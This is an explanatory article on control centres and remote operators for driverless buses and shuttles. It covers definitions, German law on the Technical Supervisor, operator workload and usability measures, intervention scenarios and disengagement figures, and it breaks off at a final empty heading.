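# Control centres and operator interfaces for remotely supervising automated vehicles in public transport

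## What does it mean to supervise a driverless bus from a distance?

In remote supervision of automated vehicles, people in a control centre help driverless buses, shuttles and taxis when the onboard software cannot resolve a situation. The vehicle drives itself, while the person in the control centre reads its messages, looks at its camera images and sends back permission or guidance over a wireless network. Driverless buses are still rare. In 2026 Norway's road authority allowed a bus in Stavanger to run without a safety driver, after a little more than three years with one on the same route. This was a first in Europe, according to Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026).

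In an ordinary case, a shuttle stops at a puddle because its software registers the reflection of nearby buildings as an obstacle. The shuttle sends a message to the control centre, where someone accepts it, looks at the video, sees that the obstacle is a reflection and lets the shuttle continue. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, simulated this scene as one of three routine tasks for a prototype workplace. They took it from a catalogue based on interviews with control-centre employees, observation and video analysis. Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl (2021), in *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, had already given twelve control-centre professionals a very similar task, in which a shuttle reports an obstacle although its sensors are intact and the cameras show nothing in the way.

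The shuttle's message is called a request for assistance, the permission to continue is called a clearance, and the person who gives it is called a remote operator.

### What the vehicle does by itself

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International that is better known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5.

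The dynamic driving task is everything the shuttle does on the road from moment to moment. It consists of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings, recognising and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres, and using lights, signals and horn. The task does not include setting timetables or choosing destinations, so a dispatcher who sends the shuttle out is not driving it. The hardware and software that perform the task make up the automated driving system.

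Engineers build such a system for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain. The limits may concern road types, speeds, places, daylight or weather. According to Xinhua's *How technology is taking on everyday challenges of urban transport* (2026), a new electric bus for Singapore uses rain sensors to adjust its speed, and its system can hand control back to the safety operator in a torrential downpour. A bus with no operator on board cannot hand over control in this way.

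This is why Level 4 automation matters. A Level 4 system performs the entire dynamic driving task inside its operational design domain, and when it cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a safe stop without human help. This minimal risk manoeuvre may end in the vehicle's current lane or on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. SAE International calls the resulting stable, stopped state the minimal risk condition. At Level 3, a person has to be ready to take over instead. SAE classifies a system as Level 3 if it relies even occasionally on a remote person for this fallback.

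A Level 4 bus must therefore be able to brake for hazards, such as the puddle, with nobody at the remote operator's desk. The operator's job is to get the trip going again. Schrank and colleagues explain that under German law, this help must never be time-critical.

A level also reflects what the manufacturer intended, and SAE doubts that any set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A transport company can learn from "Level 4" on a data sheet who is supposed to do what, but very little about how often the bus will stop in operation, for example for puddles.

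People supervise a driverless bus in the loose sense that Schrank and colleagues use, which covers any vehicle in an operator's care. SAE International reserves the word for drivers who watch over assistance features at Levels 1 and 2 and correct them when necessary, so under its definition nobody supervises a Level 4 system.

### Assisting, driving and watching

The term "remote operation" covers both remote assistance and remote driving. SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant person gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The automated driving system performs the complete driving task throughout. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag, and instructs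 the vehicle to proceed.

In remote driving, someone who is not sitting at the vehicle's own controls performs all or part of the driving task in real time. The remote driver can overrule the automated driving system on steering and speed. Under SAE's definition, the remote driver may stand next to the car with a key fob or sit on the back seat. The British standards body BSI (2023) places the remote driver beyond line of sight, which fits a control centre better.

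Remote monitoring, the observation of data from the vehicle, is harder to classify. Some researchers count it as a third kind of remote operation. In BSI's vocabulary, watching the traffic counts as remote driving if it is done in order to make immediate, safety-critical interventions, which BSI excludes from remote assistance. Someone who watches a single bus with one hand near a stop button would therefore count as driving it, even without pressing the button.

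Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) reviewed these definitions in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* and found that the definitions use quite different criteria: who starts the exchange, how often it happens, what kind of support the person gives, and where the person sits. They propose using the point where the vehicle's software processes the human input instead.

They divide that software into three stages. The sense stage locates the vehicle, identifies surrounding objects from sensor data and predicts where they will move. The plan stage selects a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then a speed profile along the path. At the act stage, a controller turns the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brake. The operator is giving remote assistance if the vehicle processes their input only at the sense or plan stage, and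 is driving if the vehicle processes it at the act stage.

In the puddle case, the clearance is either a correction at the sense stage (there is no obstacle) or an instruction at the plan stage (proceed, don't wait). This is assistance because the shuttle still sets its own speed and steers itself.

An operator can use a steering wheel and pedals and still be giving only remote assistance. In Shi and colleagues' example, a shuttle has stopped before something it cannot interpret, perhaps a shadow or a road marking, and the operator steers as if to drive straight over it. The vehicle's software extracts from this movement only the information that the object is harmless and adds it to its own interpretation of the scene, so the operator does not directly control the vehicle's wheels. If the signal from the same steering wheel went directly to the steering actuator, this would be remote driving.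 A visitor to a control centre therefore cannot tell the two apart by looking at the equipment, and even a desk with only a mouse and a touchscreen does not prove that the operator only assists.

The test is more precise than SAE's wording, but only someone who knows the vehicle's software can apply it, so a regulator would have to ask the manufacturer. It also doesn't settle the terminology. Shi and colleagues count an operator who deactivates a defective vehicle without being asked as an assistant, but under BSI's definition this would not be assistance if the danger were immediate. Two of Shi's co-authors had earlier helped propose a separate category, "remote intervention", for stopping, deactivating or releasing a vehicle. The puddle clearance could arguably belong in that category too.

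Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as part of both remote driving and remote assistance, because a person can only watch effectively with a defined purpose. A remote driver has to watch all the time. A remote assistant may look away after giving a clearance, provided the vehicle stays inside its operational design domain. An important exception, which seems to cover the puddle, is when an operator tells the vehicle to drive through a spot where it has detected an object. The vehicle may then ignore the object, which weakens its protection against a collision. Shi and colleagues regard the vehicle as outside its domain in this case and continuous watching as mandatory. SAE International is less strict and, in its example of a detour around roadworks, places the roadworks within the domain. The automated driving system can still check and override the operator's instructions, but a system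 that could not tell a reflection from a wall cannot reliably catch an operator's mistake about which one it is. On Shi and colleagues' reading, the operator should keep watching the video until the shuttle is past the puddle, even though the shuttle is driving itself.

### How researchers judge the operator's work

Before giving the clearance, the operator has to make sense of a street on a screen. Situation awareness is the usual name for this: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. These are the three levels of Endsley's model of 1995, and each depends on the one below it. Schrank and colleagues apply them to the puddle:

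- Perception: the operator sees the buildings along the street and the puddle on the road.
- Comprehension: the operator recognises the buildings in the water as reflections.
- Projection: the operator concludes that nothing blocks the road ahead and that the shuttle can continue.

An operator can fail at any level, for instance by seeing the puddle perfectly well and still taking the reflection for a wall.

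Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity. Too much leads to stress and too little to boredom, and either can impair attention. Kettwich and colleagues cite a driving-simulator study in which people with little to do but watch reacted more slowly and recognised far fewer hazards over the course of a 40-minute automated ride. A single clearance should take little effort, and Schrank and colleagues expected it to demand less than plotting a path around a parked vehicle.

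Usability is how effectively and efficiently people can do a task with a system, and how satisfied they are with it. In the puddle example, this means whether the operator gives the right clearance, how much time and how many clicks that takes, and how satisfied the operator is with the process.

Researchers who test control-centre workplaces measure these things largely with questionnaires, and four of them recur.

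| Questionnaire | What participants rate | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (NASA Task Load Index) | Workload: mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort, frustration | 1 (low) to 21 (high) in Schrank and colleagues, who also call it a 7-point scale |
| SART (Situation Awareness Rating Technique) | Demands on attention, supply of attention, understanding of the situation | Items from 1 to 7 in Schrank and colleagues; results from 1 to 5 in Kettwich and colleagues; high means more awareness |
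| SUS (System Usability Scale) | Usability of the whole system | Items from 1 to 5, combined into a score from 0 to 100; high is good |
| PSSUQ (Post-Study System Usability Questionnaire) | Usefulness, quality of information, quality of the interface | 1 to 7 in Kettwich and colleagues; high is good |

All four are self-reports, in which people rate their own experience and nobody checks their answers against what was happening on the street. This is a particular weakness of SART. Schrank and colleagues calculate its overall score as U − (D − S), where U is understanding, D the demand on attention and S the supply of attention, each as rated by the participant. An operator who feels alert and unhurried will score well, even after clearing a shuttle to drive into an obstacle. SART therefore measures how well people believe they understood a scene. To find out whether they understood it, researchers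 have to ask them questions about the scene or check their decisions.

### Why transport operators want it

The main pressure to adopt driverless buses is a shortage of drivers. In 2023 Europe had 105,000 unfilled positions for bus and coach drivers, a tenth of the total, according to *Europe’s bus and coach driver shortage widens 54%, grim outlook to 2028* (2023) by IRU, an international association of the road transport industry. Retirement will worsen the shortage, since fewer than 3% of these drivers are under 25 and more than 40% are over 55, according to IRU's *A global crisis*. Singapore relies on foreign workers for 60% of its 9,900 bus drivers, Xinhua reports.

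Rising costs and staff shortages already make it hard to keep existing services running in many parts of Germany, according to Agora Verkehrswende's *Deutschland als Leitmarkt und Leitanbieter für autonomen öffentlichen Nahverkehr*. Opinions differ on where driverless vehicles would help most. After a trial in Burgdorf, the German bus operators' association bdo points to thinly served rural areas in *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2026). Hamburg's transport company, Hochbahn (2025), expects driverless scheduled services to be by far the most important use, because they carry the most passengers.

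The British transport journalist Christian Wolmar doubts that driverless buses make financial sense anywhere. In *The useless bus*, Wolmar (2026) puts the cost of a driver for a bus that runs twelve hours a day at not much above £75,000, and argues that the sensors and the team overseeing the service will cost more. Passengers would also lose the person they ask about connections. His objection to the cost of the team is strongest if every bus needs its own operator, because the control centre then saves no wages, and it weakens with each additional bus that one operator can supervise.

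## What does the law require of the remote operator and the control centre?

How many buses one person can supervise depends partly on what the law requires of that person. Germany regulated this early, in 2021, when the Bundestag added sections 1d to 1l, on driverless vehicles, to the Road Traffic Act. The current wording is in *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909) on Gesetze im Internet, the federal justice ministry's online collection of laws. An ordinance also on that site, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV) (2022), contains the details on technology and staff.

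The Act calls the remote operator the Technical Supervisor and defines this as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and clear manoeuvres for it. A company or software therefore cannot hold the role. The vehicle's keeper, usually the transport company, must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties and must provide rooms and computer systems for this work. The AFGBV requires only that these be suitable. Its rules for keepers and supervisors do not mention screens, input devices or response times, and they do not limit how many vehicles one person may supervise.

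An authority can still limit the number indirectly. A driverless bus may run only on roads the authority has approved as its operating area, and the keeper has to prove that deactivation and clearance are possible there at all times. The authority can attach conditions to the approval and must revoke it if the keeper can no longer guarantee either function. If a control centre had too few people to answer requests, the keeper would presumably risk losing the approval, although the ordinance doesn't say how long a bus may wait for an answer.

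### Acting on the vehicle's reports

German law admits only vehicles that can drive in their operating area without intervention by a driver or permanent monitoring by the Technical Supervisor. Under this arrangement, sometimes called supervision on evidence, the operator acts when the vehicle reports a problem and may otherwise do something else.

Remote supervision works only if the vehicle detects its own problems, so the Road Traffic Act requires it to recognise its limits and report any impairment immediately. It must bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it reaches a limit, develops a relevant fault or loses its radio connection. When it needs a clearance or a deactivation, it must indicate this "visually, acoustically or otherwise perceptibly" and with sufficient time in reserve, which the Act does not define in seconds. A small symbol at the edge of a screen might satisfy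 this wording, but an operator who is looking at another bus could miss it and would have no other sign of the request.

Under a test permit, a Technical Supervisor must monitor the autonomous vehicle on site at all times, so such a trial cannot show that a control centre saves staff, although it can show how well the centre's software works.

### Four duties and what they mean for the workplace

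The Technical Supervisor's first duty is to assess alternative manoeuvres proposed by the vehicle, and to clear them if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane and the bus could pass it only by crossing a solid line, the bus would have to break a traffic rule. It therefore stops, proposes one or more manoeuvres and sends data about the situation. If the video is too poor to judge, the supervisor has no duty to clear the manoeuvre and the bus stays where it is. The workplace therefore has to show the proposed manoeuvre together with the scene, and make it as easy to reject as to clear.

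In other situations the vehicle cannot handle alone, the Act allows the operator to specify the manoeuvre. The puddle that a shuttle misidentifies as an obstacle is probably one of these situations, since driving through it breaks no rule. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself. It must check the instruction and, if carrying it out would endanger people, reject it and bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The operator needs to see that the vehicle rejected the instruction, and preferably why, or they may send it again.

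The second duty is to deactivate the automated driving system immediately when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary. Deactivation makes the vehicle bring itself to a minimal risk condition and is not a remote emergency brake. Passengers can trigger it too. The Technical Supervisor can deactivate the vehicle at any time, but the express duty begins only with the vehicle's signal. If an operator notices a danger on the video without any alert, general rules on negligence determine whether they must act. The control should in any case be reachable at all times and labelled so that nobody expects instant braking.

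Thirdly, the Technical Supervisor must assess the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any measures needed for road safety. A raw list of fault codes would make this hard. Under the AFGBV, the manufacturer's operating manual is supposed to help the Technical Supervisor react correctly to faults, which is a good reason to show the relevant page beside the fault message.

The fourth duty is the most demanding when several things go wrong at once. Whenever a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the Technical Supervisor must immediately contact the people on board and start whatever safety measures are necessary. This requires a voice connection that the operator can open without leaving the display of the stopped bus. But a bus must also stop when it loses its radio connection, and the same loss may cut off the intercom. The Act does not resolve this problem, though a second,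 independent channel would, at least for faults in the vehicle's own equipment. Even with that channel, one person cannot immediately speak to the passengers on every bus if a network failure stops ten of them.

The keeper must store the number and times of clearances, the commands that the vehicle received from outside, and connection data such as delay and available bandwidth. The federal vehicle authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), can demand these data along with the Technical Supervisor's name and proof of qualifications. After an accident, investigators could establish what the operator ordered and how good the connection was, but perhaps not what the operator saw, because the Act's list does not include the camera images. This matters to the operator because the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag (2026) treats the Technical Supervisor as a new party that can be held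 liable, in addition to the keeper.

### Who may do the job

A Technical Supervisor needs a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. They must also complete the manufacturer's training for the vehicle and hold a driving licence for that class of vehicle. The authority checks their reliability from a criminal record certificate and register extracts, and more than three penalty points disqualify a candidate.

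The industry association Bitkom objected to the academic requirements while the ordinance was still a draft. Its *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022) argued that they would make recruitment difficult without making operation safer, and that large fleets need a division of labour. The final ordinance partly meets these objections by allowing the Technical Supervisor, with the keeper's consent, to use assistants who have no degree but at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and the training ends with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions.

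Assistants may clear manoeuvres if they hold the right licence. A control centre could therefore employ former bus drivers at most of its desks and an engineer as Technical Supervisor. Drivers' skills suit this work, since judging a street scene is closer to their experience than to an engineer's. This arrangement does less to ease the driver shortage, because for a full-size bus both the engineer and the assistants need a bus licence, and transport companies are already short of people who have one.

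### After the bus has stopped

Before ending a minimal risk condition, the Technical Supervisor has to investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and then document the result. A vehicle without conventional controls may leave this condition only when the Technical Supervisor initiates this. If the shuttle at the puddle has entered a full minimal risk condition with its hazard lights on, the operator must record the cause before letting it continue. Recording would be much quicker if the workstation filled in the time, place and fault automatically.

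If a defect caused the stop, someone has to drive the vehicle manually until the defect is permanently fixed. The AFGBV does not allow this from the control centre. The driver must either sit in the vehicle or walk beside it, no more than six metres away, and drive it by remote control at walking pace. A transport company therefore needs staff who can reach a broken-down bus.

Remote driving falls under a separate ordinance, the StVFernLV, which has applied since December 2025 and allows it for a trial period. The federal government intended the ordinance as an interim measure, because technical obstacles kept operators from using much of what the rules on driverless vehicles already permitted. The ordinance treats remote driving as driving under the Road Traffic Act, so the person at the control station is legally a driver, with a driver's duties, unlike the Technical Supervisor. An employee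 who does both jobs changes legal role when switching from approving manoeuvres to steering, so the display should make the current mode obvious.

### The changes of 2026

The most recent amendment, of 12 May 2026, changes little for the control centre. Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026) describes two relevant changes. The Act's terms for the lower levels of automation now follow international usage, and new wording on test permits lets the KBA exempt test vehicles from all of the AFGBV except the sections on data storage and on the permits themselves. The exemption can therefore cover the Technical Supervisor's qualifications. The duties and qualifications for regular operation are unchanged.

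Both the regulator and industry are pressing for a larger reform. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*, the KBA's president, Damm (2026), asked for simpler approval of vehicles and operating areas and for new rules on driving and rest times where there is no driver. The transport ministry's own evaluation report gives a sobering picture of autonomous driving in Germany, according to *Verkehrsministerium sieht erhebliche Hürden für autonomes Fahren* (FinanzNachrichten.de, 2026), which cites Politico. The minister, Steffen Bilger, has since presented a paper with key points for a reform (FinanzNachrichten.de, *Verkehrsministerium will autonomes Fahren ermöglichen*, 2026).

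### Rules outside Germany

EU law mainly concerns the vehicle. Regulation 2022/1426 governs the type-approval of fully automated vehicles, and Germany accepts such an approval in place of its own vehicle permit. The regulation provides for a "remote intervention operator" if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. It does not specify how many vehicles one operator may supervise, and it leaves the staffing of control centres to national law. A German company that buys an EU-approved bus still needs an approved operating area and a Technical Supervisor.

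In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an organisation, the licensed operator, responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge. The Act leaves the detailed licensing conditions to secondary legislation and contains no staffing ratio. BSI Flex 1887, the British standards body's guide to the human factors of remote operation, provides guidance on the people and their workplaces. Shi and colleagues note that it covers remote assistance and remote driving under one heading. Because the guide is voluntary, it cannot impose a legal limit on the number of vehicles.

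Norway has permitted driverless vehicles under an Act on trials since 2018, and a bus in Stavanger now runs without a safety driver. The authority decides case by case, so any staffing requirements are in the individual permit. The authority has more freedom than its German counterpart, but a company planning a second route has less certainty about what will be required.

The UN forum for vehicle regulations was due to vote in June 2026 on a regulation for automated driving systems. Such regulations harmonise the approval of vehicles but do not license the people who assist those vehicles. A separate UN forum on traffic rules has discussed an informal paper on "remote management". According to Shi and colleagues, the term there includes driving, monitoring and assistance, which German law treats very differently.

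### Is a stopped bus safe enough?

Supervision on evidence depends on the premise that help is never urgent, because the bus can stop safely and wait. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *When Stopping Fails*. They argue that stopping reduces the risk that the vehicle hits something, but relies on everyone else being able to cope with a stationary vehicle in the road.

Their clearest example comes from Austin, Texas, in 2026. After a shooting in which three people died and 14 were taken to hospital, a robotaxi stopped in the roadway and obstructed an ambulance heading to the scene, until first responders steered the car away by hand. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and blocked traffic. The city's transport agency also reported repeated unplanned stops that held up buses and trams.

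The collection shows that such incidents happen, but not how often, because nobody counted the stops that harmed no one. It draws on news reports, hearings and public records about robotaxis and a delivery robot in American cities, and it includes no buses. Some of the incidents have little to do with stopping, such as one in which a car drove at night without headlights. In another, the text attributes a pedestrian's injuries to a sudden stop, but the accompanying table describes the vehicle dragging the pedestrian, which means it was moving. Even so, the ambulance incident in Austin refutes the claim that help is *never* urgent.

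Germany's AFGBV requires a vehicle in a minimal risk condition to be removed from the road immediately if it endangers traffic. The Technical Supervisor investigates afterwards, using stored data. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (Bitkom, 2026) calls for a workable reading of this duty, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles. That is reasonable for a bus stopped at the kerb, but less so for one blocking the exit of a fire station, which a human driver would simply move. A remote operator does not have to react as fast as a driver, since the vehicle itself brakes for a child, but minutes can matter once the bus has stopped in the wrong place.

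The stopping manoeuvre itself can also be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vehicle which brakes without analysing its surroundings is not minimising risk. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this strategy can be unsafe. The result applies to remote driving and depends on the assumed values. A Level 4 bus inside its operational design domain should be able to detect what is behind it. The problem returns if the connection fails while an operator is guiding the bus through roadworks outside that domain, because the operator can no longer help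 and the automated driving system was not designed to operate there.

Brettin and colleagues nevertheless keep the safe stop. They reason that a vehicle needs something it can do without the operator, since no one can guarantee a mobile connection. They would therefore permit remote operation only where the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, if necessary with a separate system built for that purpose. Tandon and colleagues keep the safe stop too. They accept that a vehicle with failing sensors should stop as soon as possible, and they want vehicles that also understand police gestures and spoken instructions, choose better places to stop and accept remote guidance.

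This is the stronger position for buses as well. When a bus is unsure of what is in front of it, stopping will usually cause only a delay, while carrying on may run someone over. But stopping by default works only as well as the control centre responds. The centre needs to know within moments if a stopped bus is blocking an ambulance, and its software should put that bus ahead of a shuttle waiting at a puddle, even if the shuttle's request came first.

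## In which situations does an automated bus need human help?

A double-parked van, a jammed door and a flooded road can all stop a driverless bus, but each calls for a different response from the remote operator. *A Helping Human Hand* (Kettwich, Schrank and colleagues, 2022) compiles 74 such scenarios for public transport. Hardly anyone was supervising driverless buses remotely at the time, so the researchers, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), studied people with the most similar jobs.

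They observed and interviewed control-centre staff in Hamburg and Braunschweig. They also asked three operators who rode on board automated shuttles in Hamburg about disruptions. They then reviewed an earlier EU project's videos of automated shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, and noted how the shuttles interacted with vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and infrastructure.

Each scenario consists of a cause, an event and a consequence. For example, a technical malfunction prevents the doors from closing, so the bus cannot continue. The researchers grouped the scenarios by what they involve, such as other road users, the weather, a fault in the vehicle or the state of the operator. Some of the 74 scenarios are not requests for assistance. In one, the remote operator is ill, and in another the bus brakes hard for a pedestrian or an animal, which happens too fast for anyone in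 a control centre to react.

The 2022 catalogue does not rank its scenarios. *Safety-Relevant Scenarios for Teleoperated Driving of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Schrank, Avsar et al., 2021) had announced a study in which experts would rate how likely and how critical each scenario is, but the catalogue still describes such a rating as future work. Designers therefore cannot use the catalogue to determine how often a problem such as a jammed door occurs.

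### Two other lists

In *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tener and Lanir (2023) interviewed 14 experts from car companies, start-ups and universities about automated vehicles in general and sorted their answers into eight categories. Road obstacles came up most often (40 mentions), followed by problems with road infrastructure, such as roadworks and broken traffic lights (35), technical issues (32) and weather (22). The other categories were interaction with people (19), the road surface (16), complex traffic (15) and rules (11).

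This list and the DLR catalogue agree on parked vehicles, bad weather, roadworks and technical faults. They differ most on what happens inside the vehicle. Passengers account for only six of the experts' mentions, and the experts' list has no sub-category for doors or stops. The counts reflect what came to the experts' minds, so the ten mentions of stationary vehicles and one of shadows don't measure how often each stops an automated vehicle.

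A more local list comes from the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, where a project is introducing an automated shuttle. For *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people who work on the site a map of the planned route and asked them to mark what could cause trouble. The bus drivers, marshals, event managers and traffic safety staff came up with 105 scenarios, including a stag jumping the fence, a forklift on the wrong side of the road and carpet rolls in the lane.

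The researchers then asked whether each scenario would make it hard for the vehicle to perceive its surroundings, manoeuvre or decide what to do. In 87 of the 105 scenarios, it would face at least two of these difficulties at once. Staff who know a site can name hazards that never appear in accident records because somebody always prevents the accident. But the participants had just heard a presentation on the risks of automated vehicles, and they were describing events on the site, not occasions when a shuttle had sent a request for help. If a stag leaps in front of a shuttle, for example, the vehicle must brake without waiting for the control centre.

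### What the bus needs from the operator

All three lists sort situations by what goes wrong, but sorting them by the help the bus needs is more useful to the operator.

Sometimes the bus only needs someone to interpret an object, as with the reflections in the puddle. A wrong answer can be dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a US accident investigation into a Waymo robotaxi that relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended. Waymo's software can reject such advice but did not in this case.

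In other cases the bus understands the scene but needs permission to depart from a normal rule. For example, if four vehicles arrive at once from four directions at a junction without signs, where drivers must give way to traffic from the right, each must wait for the one on its right. Human drivers usually settle this with a wave. In *A Helping Human Hand*, the operator clears the bus to go if the other road users have not resolved it first.

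A bus behind a double-parked van may need a path around it. As the DLR researchers describe this case, the bus waits and reports the obstacle. The operator then looks through its cameras, speaks to the passengers and checks whether there is room to pass. If there is, the operator sets waypoints or selects a path and gives clearance. If there isn't, the operator calls the police or another authority to clear the road and tells the passengers how long the delay may be. The operator may study the street for some time before discovering that the problem has to be solved by people on site.

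When a flood or fire closes a road, the bus needs a new route. At the Birmingham exhibition centre, it can need one on any busy day, because staff relieve congestion by sending traffic through the car parks with hand signals and temporary signs. The site's control centre may also suspend all transport when a member of the royal family lands at the nearby airport. Medojevic and colleagues point out that this control centre has no direct link to the automated vehicles, so the vehicle or its remote operator has to work out the new arrangements from the signs. A phone call between the site's control centre and the one supervising the vehicles would solve much of this. In Germany, the diversion must also stay within the bus's approved operating area.

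When a bus has a technical fault, the operator can often do little more than find out what is wrong and get the right people to deal with it. Snow or dirt may cover the sensors, or a bus may lose fluid from a leaking pipe and block the road. A fault in the video link also makes it harder for the operator to judge the problem.

Problems with doors or passengers can require human help even when the bus has no trouble with the traffic. A door fault can prevent the bus from leaving or passengers from getting on or off. *What if the Automation Fails?* (Kettwich, Schrank and colleagues, 2021) sets out what should happen in an emergency on board. The shuttle slows down and stops, at a safe spot if possible, and either the shuttle or a passenger alerts the control centre. The control centre sends the shuttle's position to the emergency services and keeps talking to the passengers while watching video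 from inside and outside. The later catalogue adds that interference on the voice link may be so strong that the operator cannot understand the passengers.

Finally, some situations need staff on site. If a bus slides off an icy road, the operator cannot move it back remotely. After a collision, the operator contacts the passengers, calls the emergency services, organises a replacement bus if necessary and documents what happened, but someone else has to move the damaged vehicle. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "field operator" for the person on site who drives the vehicle manually until the automation can take over again, or removes it if it is defective.

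### What is particular to buses

Robotaxis share most of these problems, including some involving passengers. Riders who fall asleep have set off emergency calls, according to The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026). One man in Los Angeles woke to find firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK. A driverless bus has the same problem at the terminus, where someone has to find out whether a remaining passenger is asleep or ill.

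Other problems are specific to buses, or at least much worse for them. A bus opens its doors at many stops for people who have not booked and are unknown to the control centre, so a door fault affects people waiting on the pavement as well as those on board. Many buses also carry standing passengers, who may be injured when the bus brakes hard for a cyclist, even if it avoids a collision. The operator may then have to deal with injuries that the road-facing cameras do not show.

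A timetable and a fixed route also make delays more disruptive. A robotaxi waiting behind a van delays one party and can often take another street, while a bus delays everyone at the later stops and may leave some of them behind if it takes a detour. The DLR researchers list skipped stops as a consequence of the flood scenario, so somebody has to tell the people waiting there as well as those on board.

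The fixed route probably affects the number of requests too. If roadworks are missing from the vehicles' map, every bus on the line will reach them, and each may need help until someone updates the map. Requests would then come in clusters, and a daily average would hide the busy periods. But an operator who has guided one bus past the roadworks already knows the spot when the next one arrives.

### What recorded disengagements show

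California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes the most widely used records of automated vehicles failing on the road. These are companies' reports of disengagements, or times when the automated driving system was deactivated. In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) took the counts from an existing analysis of the reports for December 2020 to November 2021. They judged which causes a remote operator could in principle deal with and matched these to example scenarios.

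| Cause | Disengagements | Could a remote operator help? | Matching scenario |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Object detection | 708 | Yes | Difficult weather, false obstacles caused by lighting |
| Path planning | 669 | Yes | Double-parked vehicle, puddle |
| Localisation | 294 | Yes | Vehicle's estimate of its own position fails |
| Trajectory planning | 254 | Yes | Complex traffic at a junction |
| Lane detection | 157 | Yes | Unmapped roadworks, problems with lane markings |
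| Actuators | 137 | No | None |
| Software components | 135 | No | None |

The five causes marked "yes" account for 2,082 of 2,629 disengagements, or 79%. This is encouraging for remote operation, since it suggests that a person with a good view of the street might be able to resolve most failures. However, the figure depends on the researchers' judgement about whole categories, and nobody tested it case by case.

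The reports seldom contain enough detail to reconstruct what happened, so Brecht and colleagues took the scenarios in the last column from other publications, including the work at DLR. Double-parked vehicles and puddles are therefore plausible examples of situations in which path planning fails, but the table does not show that they caused the 669 disengagements.

A disengagement is also not the same as a request for assistance. A safety driver may take over because a situation feels uncomfortable, even though the vehicle would have handled it. A Level 4 vehicle can also request help while its automated driving system remains active, so no disengagement occurs. The true number of requests could therefore be higher or lower than these reports suggest. Problems typical of buses are also missing, because Brecht and colleagues studied only the driving task and left out talking to passengers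 and checking for obstructed doors.

### How often vehicles ask for help

Companies that run driverless vehicles know how often those vehicles request help, but seven American companies declined to disclose how often their staff provide it, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports. In February 2026, Markey had asked them for the number of remote assistance sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions that changed what the vehicle did.

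Their reasons differ. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the truck company Aurora states only that the frequency varies. May Mobility, which provides automated transport for cities and transit authorities, replied that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that the lack of a common standard makes such figures misleading. Comparisons between companies can indeed mislead, because one might count every message from a vehicle and another only those that a person answers. But this does not justify withholding figures that a company could publish with its own definition, and a transport authority about to buy a service could reasonably insist on them.

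Waymo's figures still allow a rough upper limit on how much human help its robotaxis need. According to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet that provided over 400,000 rides a week. That amounts to 11,760 working hours a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride. If each agent helps one car at a time, the average ride cannot have needed more human attention than that, and probably needed a good deal less, since the agents must sometimes be waiting for work. The number of requests cannbe calculated from these figures, because the same total could come from many brief questions or a few long interventions.

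The number of help requests also depends on when they are counted. Waymo has said that its vehicles resolve most of their requests themselves before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*. If so, the vehicles send more than twice as many requests as people have to answer. None of this applies directly to a city bus, which has different passengers, makes far more stops and may run on less capable software.

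### What newer vehicles handle alone

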